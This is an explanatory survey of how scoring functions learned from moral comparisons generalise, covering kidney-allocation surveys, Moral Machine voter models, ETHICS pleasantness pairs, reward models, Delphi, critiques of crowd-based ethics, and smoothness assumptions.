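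## How well do scores learned from structured dilemmas predict new choices?

A structured dilemma describes every option by the same short list of features, such as a patient's age and drinking habits, or the number and kind of pedestrians in a car's path. The score is usually a weighted sum of those features, so a few weights are enough to score any combination, including combinations no judge has seen. But the predictions will only be good if people's judgments are also roughly a weighted sum of the features.

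### Eight kidney patients, three weights

The kidney survey allows a small check, because Freedman and colleagues fitted both eight separate strengths and a weighted sum of the three attributes. A score is the logarithm of a strength, so adding weights means multiplying strengths. In the weighted sum, each drawback therefore multiplies a patient's strength by a fixed factor: 0.291 for skin cancer in remission, 0.132 for heavy drinking and 0.089 for being 70.

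| Patient | Separate strength | Strength from three weights |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 1 | 1 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

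(The published table seems to attach several of the three-weight strengths to the wrong patients, because the factors don't multiply out as printed. Listing them by profile number, as here, fixes that.)

The two columns put the patients in the same order and give similar predictions. In a choice between a 70-year-old light drinker without cancer and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer, the separate strengths give the older patient a 66 percent chance of being chosen, and the three weights give 70 percent. So a weighted sum describes these patients well. But both models were fit to the same 8,092 answers, and neither was tested on held-out answers.

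The exact scores made little difference in the simulated kidney exchange, which broke ties by choosing the set of trades with the highest total score. Over 20 simulated runs of five years each, the exchange matched about 62 percent of patients with or without the scores. The scores did change which patients got a kidney, almost entirely among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the matches hardly changed. The sizes of the scores rarely mattered in these simulations, though they could in principle, since a total score might favour one top-ranked and one bottom-ranked patient over two from the middle.

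### A model for each of 1.3 million voters

The kidney scores pool everyone's answers. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) instead learned a separate model of each person from that person's comparisons, then merged the models into one and used it to make choices. They used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people on the Moral Machine website, an average of 14 per person.

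Each option is a group of characters who will die if the car takes a certain course. The data describe each group with 23 numbers: whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 character types (girl, male executive, dog and so on), and how many there are in total.

The researchers learned a voter's preferences using the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which is Thurstone's model with normally distributed noise. Each option $x$ has a score $\beta \cdot x$, where $\beta$ is the voter's list of weights.

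The researchers merged the voters' models into one by averaging their weights, because a car with failed brakes would not have time to run a million models. When a dilemma comes up, the system uses the merged model to score each option and picks the one with the highest score.

The second step is the weak point because fourteen comparisons are too few to determine 23 weights. Usually some set of weights will fit all of a voter's answers, so the weights can grow without limit and the result depends on when the optimiser stops. Errors in individual models may partly cancel in an average over 1.3 million people, but voters whose weights happen to be large will count for more than others. A later section covers this and other problems of aggregation.

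### Why so many voting rules accept the top score

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under their model, choosing the option with the highest average score agrees with nearly every familiar voting rule. The theorem covers the Thurstone–Mosteller model and the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. It treats the probability of each ranking as the share of voters who hold it. If a voting rule counts all voters equally, treats all options alike, and never turns a winner into a loser because some voters moved it up, then the option with the highest score is among the rule's winners. Plurality voting meets these conditions, as does the Borda count, which gives an option points for every option ranked below it.

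A small example shows why. Suppose options A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1 in the Plackett–Luce model. The shares of voters are then:

| A above B | Share | Same ranking with A and B swapped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 33.3% | B, A, C | 25.0% |
| A, C, B | 16.7% | B, C, A | 8.3% |
| C, A, B | 10.0% | C, B, A | 6.7% |

In every row, more voters hold the ranking with A above B than the same ranking with A and B swapped. Suppose a voting rule chose B and rejected A. If the surplus voters in each row (8.3, 8.3 and 3.3 percent) move B up to just below A and then move A down to B's old place, neither change helps A, so the rule must still reject A. But the new electorate is the old one with the names A and B exchanged, so a rule that treats options alike must now choose A. This is a contradiction, so any rule that chooses B must choose A too.

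The theorem assumes that the noise is independent and equally spread across options and, more importantly, that a single model of this kind describes the whole electorate. Real electorates can be quite different. In one example from the paper, half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count picks x. Without u and v, which no voter ranks first, it picks y. No single set of scores with this kind of noise produces such an electorate. The theorem applies only after averaging has replaced the 1.3 million voters with one model, which removes any differences between the results that voting rules would give for the real voters.

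The accuracy figures also call for caution. The researchers used artificial data with 20 voters and ten features to test how often the learned weights and the true weights picked the same winner among five options. The winners matched 84.3 percent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 percent with 100. The average Moral Machine user supplied fewer comparisons, and each user's model had more weights to learn. In a separate test, averaging the voters' true weights picked the same winner as a Borda count over their individual models up to 93.9 percent of the time.

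On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model agreed with a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2 percent of cases with two options and 95.1 percent of cases with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with the Borda count, but because both methods combine the same fitted models, their agreement doesn't measure how often either one predicts what a person would choose.

### What a weighted sum misses

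Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tested predictions of people's choices using 15.2 million Moral Machine judgments in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They trained on about 80 percent of the dilemmas and tested on the rest, keeping all judgments of a dilemma on the same side of the split. Their basic model is a weighted sum with 22 weights: a value for each of the 20 character types, a penalty if saving the group means swerving, and a penalty if the group is crossing illegally. For comparison, they trained a neural network that takes both groups as input together and can combine the features in any way.

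| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Both (the basic model) | 75.6% |
| Basic model plus six contrasts, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| Final model, with more contrasts and interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The bottom row is a rough ceiling, because no model can match everyone when people disagree about the same dilemma. It is slightly too high, since it is calculated from the same answers it predicts. The basic model comes within five points of that ceiling.

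Which model looks better depends on how much data there is. In an earlier version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the weighted sums did about as well with the amount of data in a large laboratory experiment as with millions of judgments. The network did worse than the weighted sums until it had about 100,000 judgments, and better beyond that. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) reports a similar result with simulated Moral Machine users, where neural networks did better than a more structured statistical model when that model's assumptions were wrong.

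The basic model and the network differ by only 1.2 points on average, but the basic model makes some serious mistakes on individual dilemmas. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and it can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. People saved the woman 78 percent of the time. The network predicted 80 percent and the basic model's weighted sum predicted 41 percent, so a car that followed the weighted sum would have saved the cat. The sum always applies the full penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and together they outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat. People seem to set those penalties aside when the choice is between a human and an animal.

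Agrawal and colleagues looked for such mistakes by comparing the basic model with the network instead of with the raw data. They did this because, with so many dilemmas, the largest disagreements between a model and the data often come from errors in the data. The largest was for a dilemma in which people chose to kill four humans and spare a dog and three cats in 99.4 percent of 649 responses. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 percent of responses made the same choice. Chance can't produce a difference that large in 649 independent answers, so the record is probably faulty. The network, which had learned from all the similar cases, predicted 17 percent.

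The researchers then looked for patterns in the disagreements, added features to the basic model to capture them, and repeated the process four times. The final model matched the network's accuracy, and a person could still read its weights. A more automatic approach started with all two-way and three-way interactions between the original features and dropped the ones that didn't matter, but it reached only 75.9 percent accuracy.

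Three of the patterns were interesting enough for the researchers to test on about 2,000 new participants, with predictions registered in advance:

- People mostly save humans over animals, but much less reliably when the human is a criminal. With the human in the car's path and crossing legally, 65 percent saved a criminal over a dog, compared with 88 percent for a homeless man.
- Children who cross illegally get some leniency, which they lose if an adult is with them. In the Moral Machine data, 64 percent saved a boy crossing illegally in the car's path over an old man. When a man joined each side, this fell to 52 percent. With the boy crossing legally, it was 88 percent either way.
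- When there is no crossing signal, people give the benefit of the doubt to some pedestrians and not others. A woman in the car's path, with a man on the other side, was saved about halfway between her rates for legal and illegal crossing (51 percent against a midpoint of 50). For a man in the same position it was 19 percent against a midpoint of 39.

The new experiments confirmed the first and third patterns. For the second, three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, but the published percentages show participants saving the child's side more often when an adult was present, the opposite of the Moral Machine result. Either the column headings are swapped or the experiment found the reverse effect.

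A weighted sum can't represent the second pattern, because adding the same man to both sides adds the same amount to both scores and leaves the gap and the prediction unchanged. A more flexible scoring function could, because whether a child is crossing illegally without an adult depends on only one option. But a feature such as "humans against animals" depends on both options. A model that includes such features no longer gives each option its own score, and it could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some of the 1.2 points may therefore be unattainable with any scoring function.

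### Modelling the shortcuts people use

A weighted sum also assumes that every extra unit of a feature counts the same. People who decide between kidney patients often describe something cruder. They may ask whether a patient has any dependents at all and ignore the number, or count how many features favour each patient and go with the higher count. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model with room for such shortcuts. It first transforms each feature separately, then adds up the results:

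$$P(x \text{ preferred to } z) = \sigma\left(\sum_i h_i(x_i) - \sum_i h_i(z_i)\right)$$

Each $h_i$ is a curve learned from the person's choices. It can be a straight line, a step, a curve that flattens out, or zero for a feature the person ignores. In the kidney experiments each curve could only go one way, so that more years of life gained, for example, never counted against a patient. A version with interactions lets one feature change the curves for the others. (Whether a score should have steps in it at all is a question for a later section.)

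The researchers also show that this form follows from three assumptions and some technical conditions. The assumptions are that the order in which the two options appear doesn't matter, that the chance of preferring A to C is determined by the chances of preferring A to B and B to C, and that the effect of changing two features is determined by the effects of changing each alone. Together, these give a sum of separate curves inside an S-shaped function. Adding an axiom about choices among more than two options makes that function logistic, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

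The tests used the kidney choices collected for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, from 15 people in one study and 40 in another. They also used choices from five simulated judges that followed shortcuts real participants had described. The patients had four or five features, such as number of dependents, years of life gained and drinks per day. Each judge got a separate model, trained on 70 percent of their choices and tested on the other 30 percent, with 20 random splits.

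| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate curves (logistic loss) | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Support vector machine | 89% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Generalised additive model | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85% | 82% | 79% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

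Cousins and colleagues also tried an elastic net, which did about as well as logistic regression. Their drift-diffusion model, which uses response times, reached 89 and 88 percent on the real participants. A baseline they call Bradley–Terry got 90, 78 and 77 percent. The low figures probably reflect how they set up the baseline, because logistic regression on feature differences is itself a Bradley–Terry model.

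For real people, the new model is no more accurate than logistic regression in one study and one point better in the other, which is well within the variation between participants. The four-point lead comes from simulated judges that the researchers built to use shortcuts. The main argument for the model is therefore that its curves are informative. For one participant, having one dependent instead of none made a large difference and having two instead of one made little, while years of life gained mattered only for patients with no dependents. The model predicted this participant's choices 78 percent of the time and logistic regression 76 percent, but logistic regression showed neither the step nor the interaction. The researchers leave it to future user studies to test whether the participant would recognise the description.

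Even a flexible sum of curves can't represent every shortcut. One simulated judge gives a point to whichever patient would gain more years of life, however small the difference. Because this rule compares the two patients directly, scoring each patient separately can't reproduce it exactly.

These accuracies are well above the Moral Machine's 77 percent, partly because each model here predicts only one person's choices. It therefore avoids the errors that disagreement between people causes in a model of the whole public, and loses accuracy only when that person is inconsistent or follows a rule the model can't capture.

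### Letting a language model write the list

In all these studies, researchers or survey participants decided which features to describe. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to choose the features for everyday moral dilemmas written as text. The goal is to learn one person's preferences from 20 choices, which are far too few to fit a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in the text encoder's embedding of an option.

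They first asked a language model for reasons to choose each option in a sample of pairs, then had it condense the reasons into named dimensions and kept ten. For each dimension, the language model judged which of two options rated higher. They used a Bradley–Terry fit to turn these judgments into scores, and a regression to find the direction in the embedding that best predicted the scores. Each option gets ten numbers, one for each dimension, such as moral integrity, privacy or respect for tradition. A person's score for the option is a weighted sum of these numbers.

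To test this, the researchers asked 450 people to make 20 choices each about which action was "more ethical or understandable". One group only made choices. The others also saw statements of what the model inferred from each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". Some could keep or remove each statement, and some could change it on a five-level scale. To measure accuracy, the researchers left out one choice at a time and predicted it from the others.

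For the group that only made choices, the ten named dimensions raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points over ten random directions in the same embedding. They also did somewhat better than a stronger baseline, the ten directions along which the options vary most. Using people's feedback on the statements added another 4.5 points for those who could keep or remove statements and 2.3 points for those who used the scale.

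The gains from feedback are less certain than the gain from the dimensions, because they come from settings that the researchers tuned after the experiment using other participants' data. With the settings used during the experiment, the gains from feedback shrink to 1.8 and 1.1 points, and the second is not statistically significant. Accuracy is also likely to be modest in absolute terms. In a simulation of the choice-only procedure, the ten dimensions predicted 58.7 percent of choices, compared with 52.2 percent for the random directions.

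Participants preferred the summaries of their values that took their feedback into account, but this is weak evidence that those summaries were more accurate. In a parallel study about films, people who could keep or remove statements also preferred the resulting summaries, even though their feedback didn't improve predictions.

### New combinations and missing features

The Moral Machine gives the best evidence that scores carry over to new cases. Because Agrawal and colleagues split their data by dilemma, every test case was a combination the model had not seen, and a model with 22 weights still came close to the accuracy ceiling. But the training and test cases all used the same 20 characters and two traffic rules. The mistakes, like the one with the cat, came from interactions between features, and with enough data the researchers could find and fix them.

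More data doesn't help when the score omits a relevant feature. Freedman and colleagues chose their features by asking 100 people which attributes should and should not affect who gets a kidney. Eighty named age, 53 named habits such as drinking or diet, and 44 named general health. Only 18 named dependents, so the researchers left dependents out. Yet for the participant with the step in the later kidney study, dependents were one of the two features that mattered most. Under the original kidney score, a parent of three small children and a childless patient would get the same number if they matched on age, drinking and cancer. If the childless patient drank a little less, that patient would score higher.

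Researchers sometimes leave a feature out on purpose. Most participants thought race should not count, and race can't directly affect a score if no description mentions it, though Freedman and colleagues warn that subtler forms of bias can remain.

A list written by a language model can have gaps too. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the ten dimensions along which their options varied most, which include efficiency, financial prudence and creativity. None of the ten is about how badly someone gets hurt. Severe harm may be rare in everyday dilemmas and so add little to the variation, but it could decide the cases where it occurs.

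Held-out pairs from the same survey won't reveal a missing feature, because they leave it out too.

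## How well do scores learned from written scenarios predict new judgments?

The kidney survey could only use the features its designers had chosen, whereas a scoring function that takes written scenarios as input can use anything the writer included. But the function has to infer from the words which facts matter, and it does this with an embedding of hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of a handful of weights.

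With text, it is also less obvious what counts as a new case. A test pair can be new but come from the same source as the training pairs, written by the same kind of worker under the same instructions. It can describe a kind of situation missing from the training data. Or the judges can be new, such as people from another country or speakers of another language. A score can predict judgments well in one of these tests and badly in the others, and most published accuracies are for new pairs from the same source.

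### The pleasantness task in ETHICS

The ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has over 130,000 examples in five parts. The utilitarianism part contains the pleasantness rankings described earlier. Online workers wrote the scenarios and ranked them from the viewpoint of a typical American. In one pair, someone goes on a first date, and the version where their mother insists on getting text messages during it ranks above the version where she insists on coming along.

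Seven other workers then re-ranked each pair of neighbouring scenarios, and the researchers kept a set only if a majority agreed with each comparison in it. That left about 23,000 pairs: 13,738 for training, 4,808 for an ordinary test and 4,272 for a harder one. The scenarios in some sets share a first sentence, so a model can't infer the answer from the topic alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues took language models already trained on large amounts of text, adapted each one to output a single number per scenario, and trained it further with the pairwise logistic loss. They instead gave GPT-3 five example ratings and had it rate each scenario from 1 to 10, because showing it both scenarios together would not have produced a separate score for each.

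| Model | Test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Average of word embeddings | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| BERT-base | 73.4% | 44.9% |
| BERT-large | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| GPT-3 (five examples) | 73.7% | 64.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9% | 67.4% |

These figures are probably a little high, since the researchers reported each model's best run on each test. They also didn't report how accurately people judged these pairs, so it's unclear how much better a model could do.

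Several models did worse than guessing on the hard test because of how the researchers built it. They trained small versions of BERT and RoBERTa on 80 percent of the candidate pairs and tested them on the rest, using five different splits. The pairs with the highest average loss went into the hard test, so models that resemble those two will tend to fail on it. BERT-large scored 25 points lower on the hard test than on the ordinary one, while GPT-3 scored only 9 points lower. Selecting for high loss can also collect mislabelled pairs, and some labels may be wrong because they needed only a bare majority of seven workers. Low scores on the hard test may therefore reflect the selection method or wrong labels, as well as difficulty with unfamiliar situations.

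### Pleasant for the person is not the same as right

After training on pleasantness, RoBERTa-large gave winning $100,000 a score of 15.2 and saving a thousand people's lives a score of 7.7. It gave a kiss from a beautiful stranger 8.0 and a kiss from an ugly one −7.9.

These numbers may be about right as predictions of what the narrator would enjoy. If they were moral scores, winning the money would have a more than 99.9 percent chance of being judged morally better than saving the thousand lives. The two kisses would be almost 16 points apart, although the strangers did the same thing.

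Hendrycks and colleagues also gave the model a trolley problem, in which pulling a lever makes a train hit one person instead of three. Pulling the lever scored −4.6 and not pulling it −7.9, which they describe as in keeping with utilitarianism. But no training label asked anyone to add up the welfare of several people, so the agreement with utilitarianism could be an accident of wording, and one example can't settle it. (The model's scores also shifted with small changes of wording and went wrong on quantities, as later sections describe.)

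### What later models did on the same pairs

Language models need very few labels for this task. Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, did no fine-tuning. They used an OpenAI model that turns a text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and found the single direction along which the training scenarios' embeddings varied most. They used the labels only to determine which end of that direction was the pleasant one and where to set the cut-off. This method ordered 73.9 percent of the test pairs correctly, nearly as many as BERT-large did after training on all the labels. The best result with 300 directions was 81.8 percent, the same as ALBERT-xxlarge.

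So models learn a good deal from ordinary text about what people enjoy. The dataset helped too, as Freire and colleagues point out. The workers wrote these scenarios to differ in pleasantness, so it's not very surprising that pleasantness is a main way they differ. In a more mixed collection of texts, the direction of greatest variation might have been topic or length.

Chatbots also did well without training on the pairs. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports that GPT-4, given a few examples in its prompt, scored 1.1 points below the best model on the utilitarianism task, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. Freire and colleagues cite 88 percent for GPT-4 with more elaborate prompting, but that figure is for ETHICS in general and may not apply to this task.

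### Reward models and the question in the prompt

Reward models for chatbots learn mostly from pairs of answers to users' requests, so moral scenarios test them on unfamiliar situations. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 such models on moral scenarios without training them for the task, and examined five closely.

One test used Moral Stories, a collection in which a character can reach a goal in a way that follows or breaks a social norm. In one story, Jerry is late for work and can't find his toothbrush. He either buys a new one or uses his partner's. The researchers hid the norm from the models, so the models had to score each path using what they had already learned. The five models chose the norm-following path in 88 to 95 percent of 1,000 pairs.

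That may overstate how well they score morality, because each path includes its consequences. If Jerry buys a toothbrush, he gets to work on time and a colleague compliments his teeth, but if he borrows his partner's, she leaves him and throws him out. A model that scored only pleasantness would get this pair right. Moral Stories would be a harder test if the consequences were removed or swapped.

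On ETHICS the same five models got only 70 to 75 percent. Most of the shortfall came from two of the five parts, especially the pleasantness pairs, on which the models did little better than guessing. A reward model scores an answer to a prompt, so the researchers had to put a prompt before each scenario. Their first prompt asked whether the following situation was pleasant for the person. Later they tried one that asked for a description of a situation that a person would find pleasant.

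| Reward model | Moral Stories | ETHICS, all parts | Pleasantness pairs, with the question | Pleasantness pairs, with the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 91.3% | 71.8% | 49.7% | 69.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 89.8% | 73.8% | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 89.8% | 70.3% | 41.7% | 69.3% |
| InternLM2-7B | 88.0% | 75.1% | 54.4% | 76.8% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 95.1% | 72.1% | 50.6% | 78.7% |

(The last two columns are for the ordinary test pairs only.)

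Changing the prompt raised accuracy by 15 to 28 points with the same models and pairs. The original question called for a yes or no answer. Neither a story about a pleasant afternoon nor one about an unpleasant afternoon answers it, so there was no good basis for ranking one above the other. The pleasant story is the better answer to the request in the new prompt.

Pleasantness pairs make up 37 percent of the ordinary ETHICS test, so the new prompt alone would raise INF-ORM-70B's accuracy on that test from 70 to about 81 percent.

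The other weak part was commonsense morality, where the model has to rank an acceptable act above an unacceptable one. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a second problem in their own method. They had paired neighbouring rows of the dataset, and about half of those pairs joined unrelated Reddit posts. With properly matched short scenarios and a prompt for an acceptable action, all five models scored between 96 and 99.6 percent. With the original prompt, INF-ORM-70B had ranked 39 percent of the same pairs correctly.

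Low accuracy can therefore mean that the model was answering a different question. The reverse is possible too, as the toothbrush story suggests. Rewording the prompt and reading some of the pairs is worthwhile before concluding that a scoring function lacks some moral knowledge.

The models still did poorly on the long Reddit posts with the better prompt. When one acceptable and one unacceptable post are picked at random, the models score the acceptable one higher only 58 to 66 percent of the time. Part of the difficulty must be that these posts don't come in matched pairs. Two versions of a short scenario differ only in the detail that decides the label, but unrelated posts differ in many ways, and the models have to score them on a common scale.

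Ranking high on a general leaderboard doesn't guarantee accurate moral scores either. Across 24 models, performance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, correlated strongly with accuracy on Moral Stories (0.76) and ETHICS (0.78). Among the 13 built as reward models, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.53, and neither was statistically significant. One model scored 94 percent on RewardBench but only 65 percent on Moral Stories.

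### Delphi on unfamiliar situations

Delphi, the moral question-answering model, is the best-known attempt to cover everyday morality in general. It learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgments, most of them about single situations. The first version could also compare two acts, using the pairs from *Scruples*. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* moves these comparisons to an appendix, and the 2025 journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, leaves them out.

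Its accuracy of 92.8 percent on held-out examples is therefore for verdicts such as "it's rude" or "it's okay", and can't be compared with the pairwise accuracies above. GPT-4 got 79.5 percent when given no examples.

One experiment in the journal version comes close to a comparison. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple acts, for example killing a bear, killing a bear to save a child, and killing a bear to please a child. They then checked whether Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction as people's when the context changed. It did every time, but agreement fell to 74.5 percent when the size of the change also had to match. A scoring function would pass the direction test if it ordered the plain act and the act in context correctly.

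Variety in the training data seems to matter more than quantity when predicting new judgments. A version of Delphi trained on both simple acts and acts in context reached 89.7 percent accuracy, while one trained only on simple acts reached 87.1 percent with seven times as much data.

But the researchers wrote those 259 situations themselves. The public sent Delphi millions of less predictable queries through an online demonstration, and it got some wrong, including "Mass genocide for greater good," a kind of trade-off that the Norm Bank barely covers. The phrase combines an act people condemn with a goal they approve of, and a model that has rarely seen such combinations can give the goal too much weight.

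Wording mattered for Delphi as well. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people and asked Delphi whether each group has each right. It disagreed in 1.3 percent of cases, most often for poor or homeless people and people from countries such as North Korea. When the statements said people *should* have the right, disagreement fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the original answers may have described the world as it is, where poor people often can't exercise their rights.

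These datasets also handle contested cases badly. ETHICS deliberately leaves them out, but a model trained on it will still give them a score. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether the models' uncertainty could separate contested posts from clear ones. Perfect separation would score 100 percent and guessing would score 50. The three models they tried scored between 56 and 69.

### Other judges

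There is much less evidence on how well scores carry over to new populations. The workers who labelled ETHICS were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Hendrycks and colleagues had ten workers in India relabel each short commonsense example in the test set, and the majority agreed with the original label 93.9 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the disagreements.

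That figure is reassuring only for the kind of example it covers. The researchers had avoided divisive topics and discarded any example on which fewer than four of five workers agreed, so one would expect people in different countries to agree on the rest. The Indian workers also judged single acts as wrong or not wrong, so the figure doesn't directly measure agreement on the pleasantness pairs.

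The judgments used to train Delphi came mainly from educated white Americans. Delphi had learned some customs from other cultures. It labeled a kiss on the cheek as a greeting normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also labeled eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive.

None of these studies took a score learned from one population's comparisons and tested it on another's. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used only English data. The Moral Machine's international data would allow such a test for car accidents, by training on one group of countries and predicting the choices of another. For written scenarios, someone would first have to collect the comparisons, and translation would add errors. Low accuracy could then come from different values or from poor translation, so bilingual judges would need to check the pairs.

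### Is a crowd's judgment the right thing to predict?

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) call systems like Delphi unsafe at any accuracy, an objection that would apply even to a score that predicted everyone's judgments perfectly. An earlier version of the argument, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), appeared the month after Delphi did.

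Talat and colleagues compare learning morality from crowds with a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the ox's weight, which could be measured, but there is no similar way to check moral judgments. Averaging them gives the prevailing opinion, which has included support for slavery and, in parts of Europe today, includes prejudice against Roma.

If most judges prefer an option that discriminates against Roma, pairwise training gives that option the higher score. The held-out pairs contain the same prejudice, so the test counts the score as correct.

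Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi only describes what people think. A system that answers "it's wrong" to a new question is telling the user what to do, which a survey of opinions doesn't do. Societies revise their morals through argument, but a trained model leaves people with nobody to argue with or hold responsible, which they call "populism without democracy".

Some of Talat and colleagues' complaints are about the data. The Norm Bank mixes moral judgments with other kinds. For example, Delphi says it's bad to drink soy milk if you're allergic to soy, which is health advice. Short texts also leave out context, and they cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. So even a score that predicts answers to written dilemmas very well may not predict what the same people would choose when they face the situation.

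In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts the judgments of particular people, which the researchers don't necessarily endorse, and that it isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. They defend learning from crowds by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to collect many people's judgments on many cases and look for the patterns behind them. Learning from those judgments gives researchers less room to build in their own values than writing the rules themselves would.

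To address the crowd's prejudices, they draw on Rawls's later view that general principles should correct such patterns. They built a version of Delphi that checks its verdicts against ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percent on difficult user queries and fell by 2.0 percent on the Norm Bank.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry that a crowd's prejudices must go uncorrected. It answers the point about argument less well. Someone had to choose Gert's rules, which brings back the discretion that learning from a crowd was meant to limit, and the people affected by a verdict still cannot contest it. Even the test of the corrected version treated the majority vote of five annotators as the right answer.

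Despite the objection, the accuracies are still evidence of what a certain group of people would say. A developer who wants to use a score to decide what a system should do also needs an argument for deferring to that group.

### Moral labels without human labellers

Labels may be unnecessary if language models have already learned much of what the labels would teach them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had four language models label moral examples themselves. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly adds or changes one. It tends to keep changes that make the labels, as a whole, easier for the model to predict from one another. It also removes contradictions, such as labels that rank A above B and B above A.

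On a sample from the Norm Bank, all four models' resulting labels matched the human ones at least 81 percent of the time. On commonsense morality, Mistral-7B rose from 67 to 96 percent. Within ETHICS, accuracy was again lowest on the pleasantness pairs, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 52 to 60 percent, Mistral-7B from 49 to 60, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B from 76 to 82. ALBERT-xxlarge, a far smaller model trained on human labels, had reached about the same accuracy as Llama-3.1-70B in 2020.

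Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this weakness to the difficulty of weighing consequences across several people, but these pairs only concern what would be pleasant for one person. The prompt may be a better explanation, because its first question is which statement is "more useful", and the question of whether one is more pleasant comes only after that. Given how changing the prompt affected the reward models, the test is worth repeating with a clearer question.

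They also trained a reward model to judge which of two responses is more morally reasonable, using labels derived from 4,000 self-labelled examples. It scored 71 to 75 percent on held-out Norm Bank examples, close to the score of a version trained on human labels.

That makes the method attractive where labels are expensive, but it's still unclear whose judgments the score reflects. The labels now depend on whoever wrote the language model's training text, and no one can ask those people what they meant or check whom they represent. The method can also only bring out concepts that are already prominent in the model, and a perfectly coherent set of labels can still be prejudiced. It's also uncertain whether the models worked without human labels, since their training text may have included some from ETHICS and the Norm Bank, which had been public for years.

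## Why should a moral score be smooth, and when should it jump?

The labels in the kidney survey are compatible with a score that ranks a 50-year-old patient below both the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old. To rule this out, a developer must add an assumption, usually that similar options have similar scores.

A scoring function $s$ is *Lipschitz* if there is a constant $L$ such that, for every two options $x$ and $y$,

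$$|s(x) - s(y)| \le L \, d(x, y)$$

where $d(x, y)$ is the distance between them. The constant caps how fast the score can change.

If patients differ only in age, distance can be measured in years. The three weights from the kidney survey give the 30-year-old a score of 0 and the 70-year-old a score of log 0.089, or −2.42. If $L$ is 0.1 per year, a 50-year-old's score must be within 2 points of both, which puts it between −2 and −0.42. The 50-year-old then ranks between the other two, although nobody compared the 50-year-old with either of them. If $L$ is 0.2, the score could be anywhere from −4 to 1.58, and the 50-year-old could again rank below both.

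*Limited Preference Data?* (2025), which trains reward models with extra synthetic embeddings, uses a looser condition in its theory, replacing the distance with $d(x,y)^\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the scores of two options 0.01 apart can differ by up to $0.1L$ instead of $0.01L$, so the score can change much faster over short distances.

### What the bound guarantees

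The logistic function is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. A score gap of size $g$ therefore moves the predicted probability at most $g/4$ away from one half, which gives

$$\left| P(x \text{ preferred to } y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| \le \frac{L \, d(x,y)}{4}$$

With $L = 2$ and a distance of 0.1, the model has to predict a split between 45 and 55 percent.

A smooth score makes sense when two options are hard to tell apart, but people can also be sure about a tiny difference. If 95 percent prefer a patient who has one drink a month to an otherwise identical patient who has two, the gap between their scores is 2.94, so $L$ has to be at least 2.94 per monthly drink. That bound barely constrains the score, since it lets two patients thirty monthly drinks apart differ by 88 points.

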